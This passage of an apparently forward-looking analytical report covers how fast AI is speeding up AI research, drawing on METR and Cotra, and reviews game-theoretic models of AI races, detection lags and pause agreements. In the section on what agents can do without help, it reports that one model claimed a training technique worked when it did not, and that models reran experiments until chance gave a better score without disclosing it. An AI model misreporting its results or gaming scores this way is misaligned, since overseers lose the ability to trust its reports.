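| Closed over open-weight models, hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | 3 months | 1.19 | 8 |
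| Between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, December 2025 | 0 to 3.5 months | 3 months | 1.19 | 8 |
| Over a rival with an unreleased model | Unknown | 4 months | 1.26 | 16 |

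## How fast AI progress is accelerating

Misjudging a lead by three months changes the capability gap by a factor of 1.19 if capability doubles every year, and by a factor of 8 if it doubles every month. To choose which figure to plan around, a leader has to know how fast AI is improving and whether AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's models have recently improved about twice as fast as they used to, but researchers disagree about the cause and about whether the pace will keep rising.

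*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes two views of AI's growing role in AI research. Some observers see the start of the "intelligence explosion" that the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted in 1964. Others see AI as one more research tool, like the spreadsheets that replaced paper.

### What sets the speed

How fast AI progress accelerates depends first on how much AI adds to the work of human researchers. That help matters less if new ideas get harder to find, as they tend to once researchers have used up the easy ones. A shortage of computing power can also slow research, because researchers test their ideas by training models, and those who work faster may spend longer waiting for chips. Progress keeps accelerating only if AI's contribution grows quickly enough to overcome both obstacles.

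In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) considers a case in which AI has doubled the overall pace of progress. Some progress comes from larger training runs, which AI has not sped up, so better methods must account for the whole increase. If methods used to supply half of all progress, they now have to improve three times as fast, or two and a half times as fast if they used to supply two thirds.

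The next step is to ask how much extra research labour that would take. A simple model is:

Speed at which methods improve = labour^a × computing power^(1 − a)

Labour and computing power are expressed as multiples of what they would have been without AI's help. Cotra sets a, the weight on labour, at one half. If AI adds no computing power, improving methods two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Sustaining that pace takes even more labour, because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Cotra's rough guess is that AI now multiplies the labour of Anthropic's researchers by about ten.

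The result depends heavily on *a*, which nobody knows well. Ten times the labour makes methods improve 3.2 times as fast if *a* is one half, but only 1.8 times as fast if *a* is one quarter. A strict bottleneck would limit the gain even more. In a discussion of an article by METR's Thomas Kwa, one reader considers researchers who spend half their time on work other than coding. If every project needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, even infinitely fast coding can only double their output.

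Anthropic's staff gave estimates as high as 12 times in informal polls, which seems to support Cotra's figure of ten. But METR gave the polls little weight because the respondents had not thought long about their answers. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them.

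Cotra's reasoning also explains why a doubled pace might not lead to an explosion. AI has to multiply labour by a growing factor just to keep progress at the new speed. IFP acknowledges that even full automation of AI research might only keep capability growing on its current trend.

### Twice the earlier pace at Anthropic

The strongest evidence of a speedup comes from METR's eleven-week examination of Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR used the company's own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which covers tasks with clear answers. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

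The speedup falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two possible explanations. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make its recent speedup look too large, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If so, without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much AI contributed, and the company removed METR's reasons from the published version. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also found no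 obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic removed the analysis behind that finding too, so outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning on either of the points that matter most for takeoff.

Even people who study AI progress closely had expected less acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Outsiders may have underestimated the change because they could see only public models. The capabilities of those models are consistent with a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest type of model, and no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models in METR's data are harder to explain that way.

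Under Anthropic's safety policy, a model crosses the threshold for dramatic acceleration if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists the company's thresholds for automated AI research as not reached. FutureSearch estimates a roughly 31 percent chance that Google will report crossing one before the end of 2027.

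### Feedback or a late start

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation for Anthropic's late 2025 speedup in a November 2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). Anthropic may have gained from the training method that OpenAI had used a year earlier for its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed when it introduced those models in 2024, while Anthropic had no such speedup that year. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's speedup, because agents were still too weak to help much.

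If so, the doubling in pace is a one-time change. OpenAI's progress stayed roughly constant after its own speedup, and Anthropic's might too. This would also help explain why Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speedup across the industry as of August 2026, because a company can catch up by adopting a method its rival already uses without speeding up the whole field.

METR partly accepts this account, since it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the gains of late 2025. Its 80 percent guess applies to the acceleration in October 2026. If AI is driving the speedup, Anthropic's pace should keep rising as its models improve, but if the speedup comes from a late start with reasoning models, the pace should stay at about its present level.

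In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a blogger redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit an intermediate reading, in which progress jumped at Mythos and then continued 1.63 times as fast as before. A jump from building a larger model gives a leader a one-off advantage, but a steeper trend widens the gap every month. Telling the two apart would take results from several more models.

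### What agents can do without help

OpenAI has measured how often its agents finish research tasks by themselves. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company sorts tasks by the time it estimates a person would need. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
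| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. But researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so some of the change may come from people learning what agents are good at. Success also varied widely with the type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

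Anthropic's account of recursive self-improvement draws on similar results. IFP reports that the company's models now clearly outperform people at speeding up AI training when given the same amount of time. In a research project on an open problem in AI safety, the models improved performance by 97 percent, while two researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23 percent.

In these projects, agents had a score to improve. They have done much worse when they had to invent a significant new method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one people had recently published. The models had never seen the published technique, in which an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

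OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous assessment. Its technique made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 percent after Epoch AI adjusted for that. The technique from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did not improve performance, although the model reported that it had. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and neither write-up explained this properly. A person would have to check all such work, which reduces the labour that agents save.

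Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably been trained on the original paper. Even so, Astra only partly rebuilt the published method, which was enough for the highest score, and Fable 5.1 abandoned its attempt after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks. But they tested only one technique, and they think the models did far better than models from a year earlier would have.

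*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* details the first results of Kapoor and colleagues' tests. Researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to answer them. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly.

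These failures are consistent with METR's finding that progress has doubled, since agents can speed up research by writing code and running experiments while people choose the questions. METR also found that AI had not yet carried out any major, high-impact model-training task independently. But the failures are evidence against the claim that companies are about to remove people from the process. As long as people decide what to try and check the results, their speed limits how far research can accelerate.

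### What forecasters expect

Forecasts can seem to disagree more than they do because they refer to different events. Full automation of AI research would come roughly at the start of takeoff, and superintelligence near its end.

The earliest forecasts extend recent trends. Cotra writes that if acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. In a simple METR model that IFP cites, AI automates more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032.

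*AI 2027* places the most dangerous stretch of progress in late 2027. Mowshowitz says METR's results put the real world several months ahead of that schedule, and Cotra thinks they suggest faster progress than the scenario's writers have projected. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, takeoff takes 18 months at full speed.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within about two years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. Mathematics may be a poor guide to AI research, however, because judging whether a research direction is worth pursuing is harder than checking a proof, which a computer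 can do.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate from the same month, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. A leader would still have to take that chance seriously, since a mistake about its lead would do the most harm during an intelligence explosion.

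### What a three-month error would cost

None of these sources gives a doubling time for overall capability, so the conversions below are rough calculations for comparison, not the forecasters' own estimates.

One measure of AI progress is the length of task that AI can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. According to IFP, this length doubles about every seven months. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's Jack Clark, lists figures that imply faster growth, from 30 seconds in 2022 to about six hours in 2025. That is 9.5 doublings in three years, or one about every four months.

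The table shows how much a three-month error would change the capability gap at different speedups, for both doubling times. The figures assume that a speedup on METR's index would shorten the doubling time of task length in proportion.

| Speedup over the earlier pace | Effect of the error if the earlier doubling time was 7 months | Effect if it was 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 1.68 |
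| 1.4 times, with all developers' models | 1.52 | 2.07 |
| 2 times, METR's central estimate | 1.81 | 2.83 |
| 3 times, near the top of METR's range | 2.44 | 4.76 |

Whether the doubling time is seven months or four matters almost as much as whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. Even the highest figure in the table is well below the factor of 8 that monthly doubling would produce. Progress would have to run at four to seven times its earlier speed for capability to double every month, so capability is probably not compounding that fast yet. A three-month error today would usually change the gap by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

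Forecasts give a wider range. For forecasts that give a date, suppose that AI becomes a thousand times more capable, or doubles in capability ten times, between December 2026 and the forecast event. The AI Futures Project's example starts later, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering.

| View | Event | Average doubling time | Effect of a three-month error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, median | Full automation in 2040 | 16 months | 1.14 |
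| Patel | AI equals the best experts in every field by 2030 | 3.7 months | 1.75 |
| Erdil, 20 percent chance | AI surpasses every human expert before 2029 | 2.5 months | 2.3 |
| AI Futures Project's example | Takeoff lasts 18 months | 1.8 months | 3.2 |
| Cotra's naive extrapolation | Superintelligence within a year | 1.2 months | 5.7 |

The thousandfold rise is arbitrary. If it were a millionfold rise, every doubling time would halve and every factor in the last column would be squared, so the largest would be 32. The table also uses averages. If progress accelerated along the way, the effect would be smaller than the table suggests at the start and larger near the end.

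A three-month mistake would do a leader much less harm if Erdil's median is right than if Cotra's extrapolation is, but the leader can't know in advance which is right.

### The measurement that would help most

The most useful measurement would be how much faster methods improve when AI does more of the research and computing power stays the same. That would show how far computing power limits research, which is the main unknown in Cotra's calculation. A company could give similar teams equal computing power, let some use its newest model and others a year-old one, and compare the improvements they find over several months.

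Suppose one team uses the newest model, which multiplies its labour by 40, and a second team uses an older model, which multiplies its labour by 10. If labour and computing power matter equally, the first team should improve its methods twice as fast as the second. If labour has a weight of only one quarter, the first team should be 1.4 times as fast. Repeating the comparison with each new model would show whether AI's contribution was growing faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. A company in a race may be reluctant to deny some researchers its best model, so it might have to use small teams for the comparison.

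Other measures would answer narrower questions. Epoch AI has listed more than 60 AI research tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. Repeating the ratings would show which work still depends on people, but a company could automate most of the list and gain little speed if the remaining tasks delayed everything else. Epoch AI also plans to repeat and expand its test of whether AI can invent new methods. If a model matched the human result, that would be strong evidence that one of the main remaining limits had gone.

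Some of the data needed to test METR's explanation against nostalgebraist's probably exists already. Anthropic showed METR its figures on training methods, use of computing power and the scores of unreleased models. Outsiders could run the test if the company published how quickly its methods were improving, separately from the growth of its training runs.

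## Whether hidden progress is detected in time

A leader that slows down on the understanding that its rival will too has to find out in time if the rival breaks its word. Economists and political scientists study this problem with game models, in which each side makes its best choice given what it expects the other to do. A set of choices is an equilibrium if neither side could gain by changing its own choice alone. In most of these models, restraint is harder to sustain when each side learns late what the other has done. Whether a faster takeoff makes late detection more harmful depends on how danger, safety research and patience change as AI speeds up.

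### When more information makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster, so a level of 0.3 means a 70 percent chance of disaster. Teams also have a level of enmity, e, which measures how bad they would find a rival's success. At 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

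If every team knows every other team's capability, the result is simple:

Winner's safety = margin / e, up to a maximum of 1

The margin is the difference in capability between the top two teams. If the leading team took more precautions than its margin allowed, it would lose to the second team, which could cut its own precautions. With an enmity of 1 and a margin of 0.1, the probability of disaster is 90 percent.

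The paper's formulas give the following risks of disaster for two teams.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong enmity (e = 1), capability matters a lot (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Weaker enmity (e = 0.5), capability matters little (μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the top row, the race becomes more dangerous as the teams learn more. Teams that discover they are nearly level cut their precautions drastically, while teams that know nothing cannot tell whether cutting them would make a difference. With five teams instead of two, the 42 percent rises to 67 percent, because the top two teams are more likely to be nearly level.

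The bottom row is an exception. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks whenever that capability is low, and it is nearly always low when μ is small. When both capabilities are public, the winner takes risks only if the race is close.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their version, two states compete and luck plays a part:

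Chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × margin in score))

The number m is the decisiveness of the race. A margin of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning if m is 1 and an 88 percent chance if m is 10. Decisiveness is low when researchers have to search widely for an idea that works and high when they are improving a technology they already understand.

When luck also affects the outcome, publishing both sides' capabilities usually makes the race safer than letting each side know only its own. States that find they are far apart in capability compete less, and this outweighs the corner-cutting by states that find they are close. Publishing makes the race more dangerous only when the race is highly decisive.

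These two effects correspond to the two mistakes about a lead. A leader that has underestimated its lead learns that it has time for more safety work, while one that has overestimated its lead may respond to the truth by cutting safety to stay in front. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the first case with the Manhattan Project. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. The government went ahead partly because it was uncertain about Germany's progress, and Albert Einstein later said he would not have supported the project had he known that Germany would fail.

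Neither model includes time, so neither can directly show the effect of takeoff speed. But a lead of the same number of months is a larger capability gap in a faster takeoff, which probably makes the race more decisive. If so, publishing capabilities could reduce the danger in a slow takeoff and increase it in a fast one.

Before a technology is ready, narrowing the gap between rivals can raise or lower the danger, depending on how hostile the follower is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a moderately hostile follower holds off from using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A very hostile follower that is close behind may instead risk using the technology before it is safe, and letting that follower catch up can then reduce the danger.

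### Slowing down against a rival that keeps racing

A leader that slows down can usually speed up again if its rival does not follow. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm's AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

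Pacing means advancing exactly as fast as safety research. A firm that races instead gains capability faster by 1 − g. Its own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow faster than under pacing by (1 − g)(α − β). If one firm races instead of pacing while the other's path stays the same, the racing firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)α.

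Fudenberg and Koh compare these gains with the effective hazard, a single rate of disaster that summarises how dangerous it is to race from the safety threshold. The comparison gives three levels of risk. The last column uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

| Risk | What can last | Effective hazard in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| Intermediate | Either racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
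| High | Pacing, but not endless racing by both | Above 1 |

When the risk is low, firms prefer racing together to pacing together, so they have no reason to cooperate. When it is high, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. When it is moderate, both firms would be better off if both paced, but each should race if it expects the other to.

In one example the effective hazard is 0.9 and the leader's capability is 0.20, exactly at the safety threshold. The follower's capability is 0.10, and the follower races to catch up. If the leader slows down until the follower draws level, and the follower then keeps racing, slowing down is worth 0.3396 per unit of the leader's initial profit. Racing from the start is worth 0.3448. The leader loses only about 1.5 percent by slowing down, but a profit-maximising firm would still refuse.

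If the follower also slows down once it has caught up, the same formulas put the value to the leader of slowing down at about 0.370. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks the follower is at least 17 percent likely to do the same. The threshold is this low because the leader can see immediately whether the follower has slowed down, and can resume racing if it hasn't.

Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. But even if safety research advanced almost as fast as AI can advance, endless racing could remain an equilibrium. The firms in the model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would have more reason to pace.

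### How much a lag can hide

Firms do not see each other's newest models immediately. Fudenberg and Koh add this delay by assuming that a firm keeps each model internal for a fixed lag, L, and that its rival learns of the model only when it is released. The firms pace until one sees that the other has stopped pacing, and then both race forever.

A firm that secretly races can gain a head start of (1 − g) × L before its rival notices, where L is the detection lag. The rival then races too, but it cannot erase the head start. At low risk, pacing fails whatever the lag, and at high risk it can last despite any lag. At intermediate risk, it lasts only for lags up to a critical value, L*, provided that the hazard never rises above the upper threshold.

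The head start is easier to picture in doublings. If capability doubles every D months at full speed:

Hidden capability gap = 2^((1 − g) × L / D)

Suppose both firms have agreed to develop AI at half speed, but one secretly works at full speed for four months before the other finds out. That is about as long as OpenAI took to release o3 after announcing it. If capability doubles every 12 months at full speed, the cheating firm's AI will by then be 1.12 times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every month, it will be four times as capable.

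That is the most direct link between detection and takeoff speed, but it does not settle whether firms will cheat. The danger and the value of future profits matter too. The trade-off is easiest to see when the hazard is a constant λ for any firm beyond the safety threshold. With r for the discount rate, which measures how much less a firm values profits the later they come, the equations become:

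Value of secretly racing = 1/a − (1/a − 1/b) × exp(−a × L)

Value of pacing = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

Here a = r − α + βg + λ and b = r − α + β + λ. With r = 3, λ = 0.9 and the other numbers as before, pacing is worth 0.4. Secretly racing is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once and 0.417 if it never notices. Pacing and secretly racing are worth the same if the rival takes 0.61 units of time to notice.

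One unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. If that is 12 months, the critical lag is 7.3 months. If AI research then doubles in speed, one unit of time shrinks to six months. A discount rate or hazard that stays the same per month is half as large per unit, and safety research that continues at its old monthly pace makes half as much progress per unit. The table shows how each change affects the critical lag.

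| What doubles | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.3 months |
| Capability research, safety research, monthly hazard and discount rate | 3.7 months |
| Capability research, safety research and monthly hazard | 8.5 months |
| Capability research and monthly hazard | 1.0 month |
| Capability research and safety research | None |

If everything happens twice as fast, firms have half as long to detect cheating. But firms have little reason to become less patient just because AI is improving faster. If their discount rate stays the same, they care more about what happens after the rival finds out, when both are racing towards a disaster. In this example, that makes a slightly longer detection lag tolerable than before.

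If safety research does not keep up, pacing means holding AI to a quarter of its full speed instead of half. Cheating then gains a firm more, so other firms have to detect it within a month. If the monthly hazard does not rise with the pace of AI, racing becomes so attractive that no amount of monitoring can sustain pacing.

These numbers illustrate the direction of each effect and are not forecasts, since a discount rate of 3 a year would make a firm extremely impatient. Judging from them, a fast takeoff seems to make late detection more damaging mainly when safety research falls behind. Fudenberg and Koh would shorten the detection lag by letting outside evaluators such as METR report on internal progress.

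The assumption that a model does no harm until its release is doubtful. The research model that led OpenAI to pause training in September 2026 had not been released. If internal models are dangerous, a rival working in secret can cause a disaster before anyone outside can detect its progress.

### Stopping first, or waiting for proof

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, consider a harder choice, in which a firm that stops can never restart. The danger comes from developing new technology rather than using it, so the danger ends once both firms stop.

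If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where it would stop if its rival were standing still. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see that it has stopped and have no reason to continue.

A detection lag removes that assurance. While the news is on its way, the firm that has stopped loses ground, and its rival's progress keeps the danger alive. In a version with constant rates, racing forever becomes an equilibrium if:

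Average detection lag > (λ − α + β) / (r × α)

With λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and r = 0.1, the limit is 15 units of time. If a unit is a year, racing carries a 63 percent chance of disaster each year, and even monitoring that takes several years on average is fast enough to rule out endless racing. With faster monitoring, both firms eventually stop, but they tend to stop later than is best because each would like the other to stop first. This delay shrinks as detection improves.

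A faster takeoff makes the overshoot more serious, because the rival gains more capability before news of a stop arrives. It does not change the 15-year limit if each step in capability stays equally dangerous and firms keep the same yearly discount rate.

The argument so far assumes that each firm trusts the other to respond sensibly. Fudenberg and Koh next allow for a rival that will never stop, whatever it learns. Two rational firms could still agree to stop on the same day, but each would be tempted to continue until it had confirmed that the other had stopped. Better monitoring strengthens this temptation because it shortens the wait for confirmation.

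Better monitoring also helps a firm that stops first, because a rational rival will learn of it and follow sooner. The two effects can pull in opposite directions. In an example with the same rates as before, each firm believes there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational:

| Average detection lag, if one unit is a year | Outcome |
|---|---|
| More than 28 months | Rational firms can stop together at once, though they may also race forever |
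| About 7 to 28 months | Every equilibrium ends in disaster, because nobody stops |
| Less than about 7 months | Stopping first can pay, and rational firms can again stop at once |

Cutting the lag from three years to one would therefore eliminate the chance of an early stop, but cutting it to six months would restore it. Even then, two rational firms might still race forever. With a six-month lag, the probability of this in the model is at most about 90 percent at such low trust, but less than 1 percent if each firm thinks its rival has a 50 percent chance of being rational.

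The perverse effect arises when trust is very low. In this example, it disappears once firms see more than about a 12 percent chance that their rival is rational. It also disappears at 8 percent if progress runs twice as fast while the yearly discount rate and the danger of each step stay the same. A leader that monitors poorly and deeply distrusts its rival could still make matters worse by improving its monitoring only halfway.

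### How long a country has to respond

Countries that agree to pause can restart if they detect cheating, but they must detect it before the cheater's secret progress becomes decisive. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* calculates how long they have. In its main example, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that halts, because 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion. Gan inferred the 81 percent from the AI Futures Project's judgments about the length of the lead and the time China would need to catch up.

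The 12 months a follower needs to catch up shrink during a pause, even if both countries comply. Their computing power doubles every six months, so a secret project that starts later runs faster. A follower that starts cheating after a year needs 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. A leader that takes ten months to discover a breach would therefore discover it in time if it began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later. The only exception is a pause due to end before the follower caught up.

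Monitoring can also deter cheating without catching every cheat. In Gan's example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a breakout (a secret advance that the other side does not answer in time) and 1.0 from an open race. A cheat caught in time ends up in the race. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 32 percent:

3.2 × 0.68 + 1.0 × 0.32 = 2.5

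As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors need to work more intensively to keep the chance at 32 percent, so monitoring costs more. Eventually it costs more than the agreement is worth to the countries. With Gan's numbers, this happens when a country has less than 6.9 months to respond, a threshold he calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to that threshold 18.9 months into the pause.

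A one-month delay between discovering a breach and restarting moves the date earlier, to month 14.8. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it later, to month 31.8, and doubling the cost makes the agreement impossible from the start. All these dates rest on invented payoffs. A 32 percent chance of detection would also do little to reassure a leader whose rival cheats anyway, since the rival would escape detection about two times in three.

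The threat to restart has to be believable too. In the full scenario, a race that begins at the start of the pause carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would rather let the follower win than restart, and the follower knows it. The race becomes safe enough for the threat to work only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement can then last only until month 10.4.

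A leader that is overtaken may still recover. If the follower in the main example cheats throughout a 36-month pause, it passes the leader, but the leader still finishes takeoff first, in month 39.6. Once the follower is in front, it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's pace. The breakout is therefore decisive only if the follower can use its temporary advantage to lasting effect, such as by acting against the leader before the leader recovers.

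When Gan doubles the length of takeoff from 18 to 36 months but keeps the follower's lag at six months and its catch-up time at 12, the last date at which the agreement works moves only from month 18.9 to month 19.1. Because the lag and catch-up time are fixed in months, this shows only that a given number of months' warning is worth about the same in either takeoff. Faster growth in computing power matters much more. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, the last date moves to month 10.9.

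Takeoff speed matters more between equally capable countries. A country that cheats is then ahead from its first day, and whether an agreement can hold depends on how large a lead would make its breakout decisive. If it needs 12 months of full-speed progress, the agreement can last until month 12.4. If it needs only six, no agreement is possible, because six months is shorter than the critical window. If a tenfold capability gap is decisive and capability doubles every month, two equal countries would have only 3.3 months, too little time to deter each other unless monitoring became much cheaper.

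### A leader unsure of its own lead

None of these models includes a leader that misjudges its lead and gradually corrects the estimate. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm knows exactly where its rival stood one lag ago. In *Racing to Ruin*, the firms start level and know it. In Gan's model, the countries know how far apart they are when the pause begins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for uncertainty about a rival's capability, but each state knows the correct odds and chooses only once. The models therefore cannot show which mistake about a lead is worse, or how much longer a leader takes to discover such a mistake than to discover cheating.

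A small change to Armstrong and colleagues' model illustrates how underestimating a lead could raise the risk of disaster. Suppose the leader's true margin is 0.4 and enmity is 1. If the leader knows its margin, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the risk is 60 percent. If it believes the margin is only 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the risk rises to 80 percent.

Now suppose the true margin is 0.2, but the leader believes it is 0.4 and chooses a safety level of 0.4. A follower that knows the true margin can win with a level just below 0.2. The risk of disaster is about 80 percent, the same as if the leader had known its true margin, but now the follower wins. In this version, underestimating a lead makes the outcome more dangerous, while overestimating it changes who wins. Someone who fears a particular rival could reasonably consider either result worse.

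Gan's equations show how overestimating a lead would undermine monitoring. A follower that has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing catches up in 4.4 months if it is six months behind, and in 2.6 months if it is three months behind. A leader that believed it was six months ahead when it was only three months ahead might accept inspections that reveal a breach within four months, but by then the follower would already have passed it.

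Inspectors can also report breaches that didn't happen, which Gan leaves out. If each monthly inspection had a 2 percent chance of wrongly reporting a breach, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 36-month pause would be 52 percent. A leader that resumed development after any report would probably start a race for no reason. It could wait for confirmation, but the faster takeoff is, the more a real cheat would gain in the meantime.

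Finally, the models cannot show whether anyone is in a position where monitoring would help. Detection affects pacing only when the risk is intermediate, and estimates of the risk of catastrophe from AI range from about 5 to 75 percent. No one has measured how long a large secret training project would stay hidden. The known delays in releasing AI models and reviews come from companies that were not trying to hide the work's existence.
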